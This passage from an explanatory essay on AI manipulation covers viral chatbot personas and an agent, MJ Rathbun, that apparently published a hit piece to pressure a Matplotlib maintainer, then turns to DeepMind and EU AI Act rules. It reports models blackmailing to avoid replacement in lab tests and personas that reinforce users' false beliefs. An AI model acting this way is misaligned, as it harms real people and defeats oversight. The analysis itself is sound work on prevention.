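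Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sharp rise in early April. The activity declined in August after OpenAI retired GPT-4o, though the company restored the model within days when users protested. Heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness and an interest in mysticism seemed to make people more susceptible. She thinks most of the personas harmed their users by reinforcing false beliefs, but that psychosis was uncommon. Her account is an informal survey of people who posted in public, so it cannot show how common any of this was.

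It is tempting to conclude that the personas wanted to reproduce, but a prompt can spread without wanting anything, just as a chain letter can. What matters is how many new posts each post leads to:

new posts = readers × share who try the prompt × share for whom it works × share who then post their own

Suppose 1,000 people read each seed, it works for half of those who try it, and a tenth of the people it works for post a seed of their own. Half is realistic, since about half of the few seeds Lopez tried on ChatGPT 5 produced the right sort of persona. If 1% of readers try it, each post leads to 0.5 new ones, and the seed dies out. If 4% try it, each post leads to two, and the number of new posts doubles every round. Among thousands of odd conversations, people will most often see those that include a request to pass them on, even if the model produced that request by chance.

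Lopez considers whether some personas were acting deliberately. Her best evidence is that people with very different interests arrived at the same themes, apparently without copying one another. But they were mostly using the same model, which would tend to produce similar text from similar requests. She also found personas that opposed Spiralism, which seemed to mirror their users' own views. That would be strange for an agent trying to spread the doctrine. Better evidence of a goal would be a persona that kept trying to recruit people through a user who had no interest in the subject, and that changed its approach when one method failed. Lopez thinks it most likely that the spread was mostly accidental.

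A commenter on Lopez's post objected that the word "parasitic" leaves out what the users believed. Someone who posts a strange text because they think it will help a conscious being in distress is acting out of ordinary kindness, based on a mistake. The commenter compared Lopez's account to describing Christianity as a text that infects people, without mentioning what Christians believe. Lopez replied that a host's good motives do not make a parasite harmless. Both can be right, but the objection matters for prevention. If belief in the chatbot's consciousness drives the spread, developers could do a lot to reduce it by stopping models from falsely claiming to be conscious. *Persona Parasitology*, a later post, examines what the comparison with parasites predicts, which is a fair test of whether it is more than a vivid description.

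These groups were also much looser than a fictional hive mind. Nobody controlled the personas as a group, and no signal entered anyone's brain. Many users left, most often because the chatbot told them an obvious lie.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

An AI that can publish online does not need a user to post for it. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. According to a news summary in the AI Incident Database, he cited a rule that contributions must come from people. A post of about 1,100 words attacking him then appeared on the agent's blog. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) describes the post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. The agent later posted an apology.

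The agent's anonymous operator eventually came forward and said the project was a social experiment. The operator had told the agent to find and fix errors in scientific software and to blog about its work, and usually answered its questions with a few words such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. The operator's statement includes the line "I did tell it what to say", but the surrounding sentences suggest that a "not" is missing.

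The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, push back against bullying, not stand down, and not be an asshole. Nothing in the file mentioned attacking people. The agent was allowed to edit the file, and the operator was unsure when some of the combative lines had appeared.

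Nobody has confirmed this account. If it is true, the agent had a goal and a quarrelsome personality and came up with the idea of applying pressure by itself. Shambaugh gives a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a person wrote it while pretending to be an AI. The evidence for autonomy is that the code, the attack and the apology all came within 59 hours of continuous activity, and that the research was too fast for a person working by hand. However, the operator is anonymous, did not supply full logs and had reasons to play down any involvement. One commenter suspected that someone had been role-playing through the agent.

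Shambaugh thinks the agent's exact degree of autonomy makes little difference to the victim, since either version shows that personal attacks have become easy to produce. Autonomy matters more for prevention. Making operators identifiable is the remedy for attacks they order, but if the agent chose the attack, somebody also has to limit what agents can publish without approval, because even a fairly ordinary personality file may be enough to trigger an attack.

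Zaman and colleagues cite worse behavior in laboratory tests, where models threatened with replacement resorted to blackmail. The tests were staged, whereas Shambaugh was a real person who had not agreed to take part in any test.

### What developers and lawmakers prohibit

Google DeepMind has added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, describes the threshold as exploratory. It is meant to identify models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in direct conversations, in ways that could lead to severe harm. The company's tests for this include the experiments on Gemini 3 Pro. King warns that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere, and says the company next plans to study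 audio, video, images and AI agents.

This wording fits the case of a swindler using a powerful model better than it fits the others. A chatbot that had learned on its own to target susceptible users would be dangerous even if nobody misused it. Google DeepMind measures how often its model manipulates without explicit instructions, but a threshold based on misuse does not define what rate would be too high.

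Other developers have said less about manipulation specifically. Akbulut and colleagues note that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI refer to it, or to related ideas, in public documents about their models. The Anthropic work they cite measured how persuasive its models were rather than how manipulative. Common testing standards are still at an early stage. Zaman and colleagues' results suggest that any standard should cover several kinds of task, because a model may pass on one kind and fail on another.

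Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans manipulative AI only if it causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its results. If a chatbot frightens Anna into paying £40 too much for a smoke alarm, her loss alone would hardly qualify. Akbulut and colleagues point out that small harms to individuals can add up to a large harm to society. The Act also counts harm to groups, so a regulator might argue that a million such sales met the condition, but that would be harder to prove.

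The Act does not clearly cover manipulation that a model learned from feedback. It refers to "purposefully manipulative" techniques, and nobody intended such a model to manipulate people. However, the recital that says a provider need not have intended harm suggests that the Act covers it anyway. A separate part of Article 5 bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those that come from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Being gullible might not count, so the ban might not cover the model that targeted 2% of its users.

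Evidence will also be a problem. Counting scare stories in the chat logs would not show that a system had impaired anyone's decisions, because such tactics poorly predicted whether people changed their minds. A controlled experiment could measure the effect on decisions, but researchers cannot ethically cause participants significant harm, which is why Akbulut and colleagues used invented supplements and small bonuses. Proof of actual harm would therefore have to come from people a system had already hurt.
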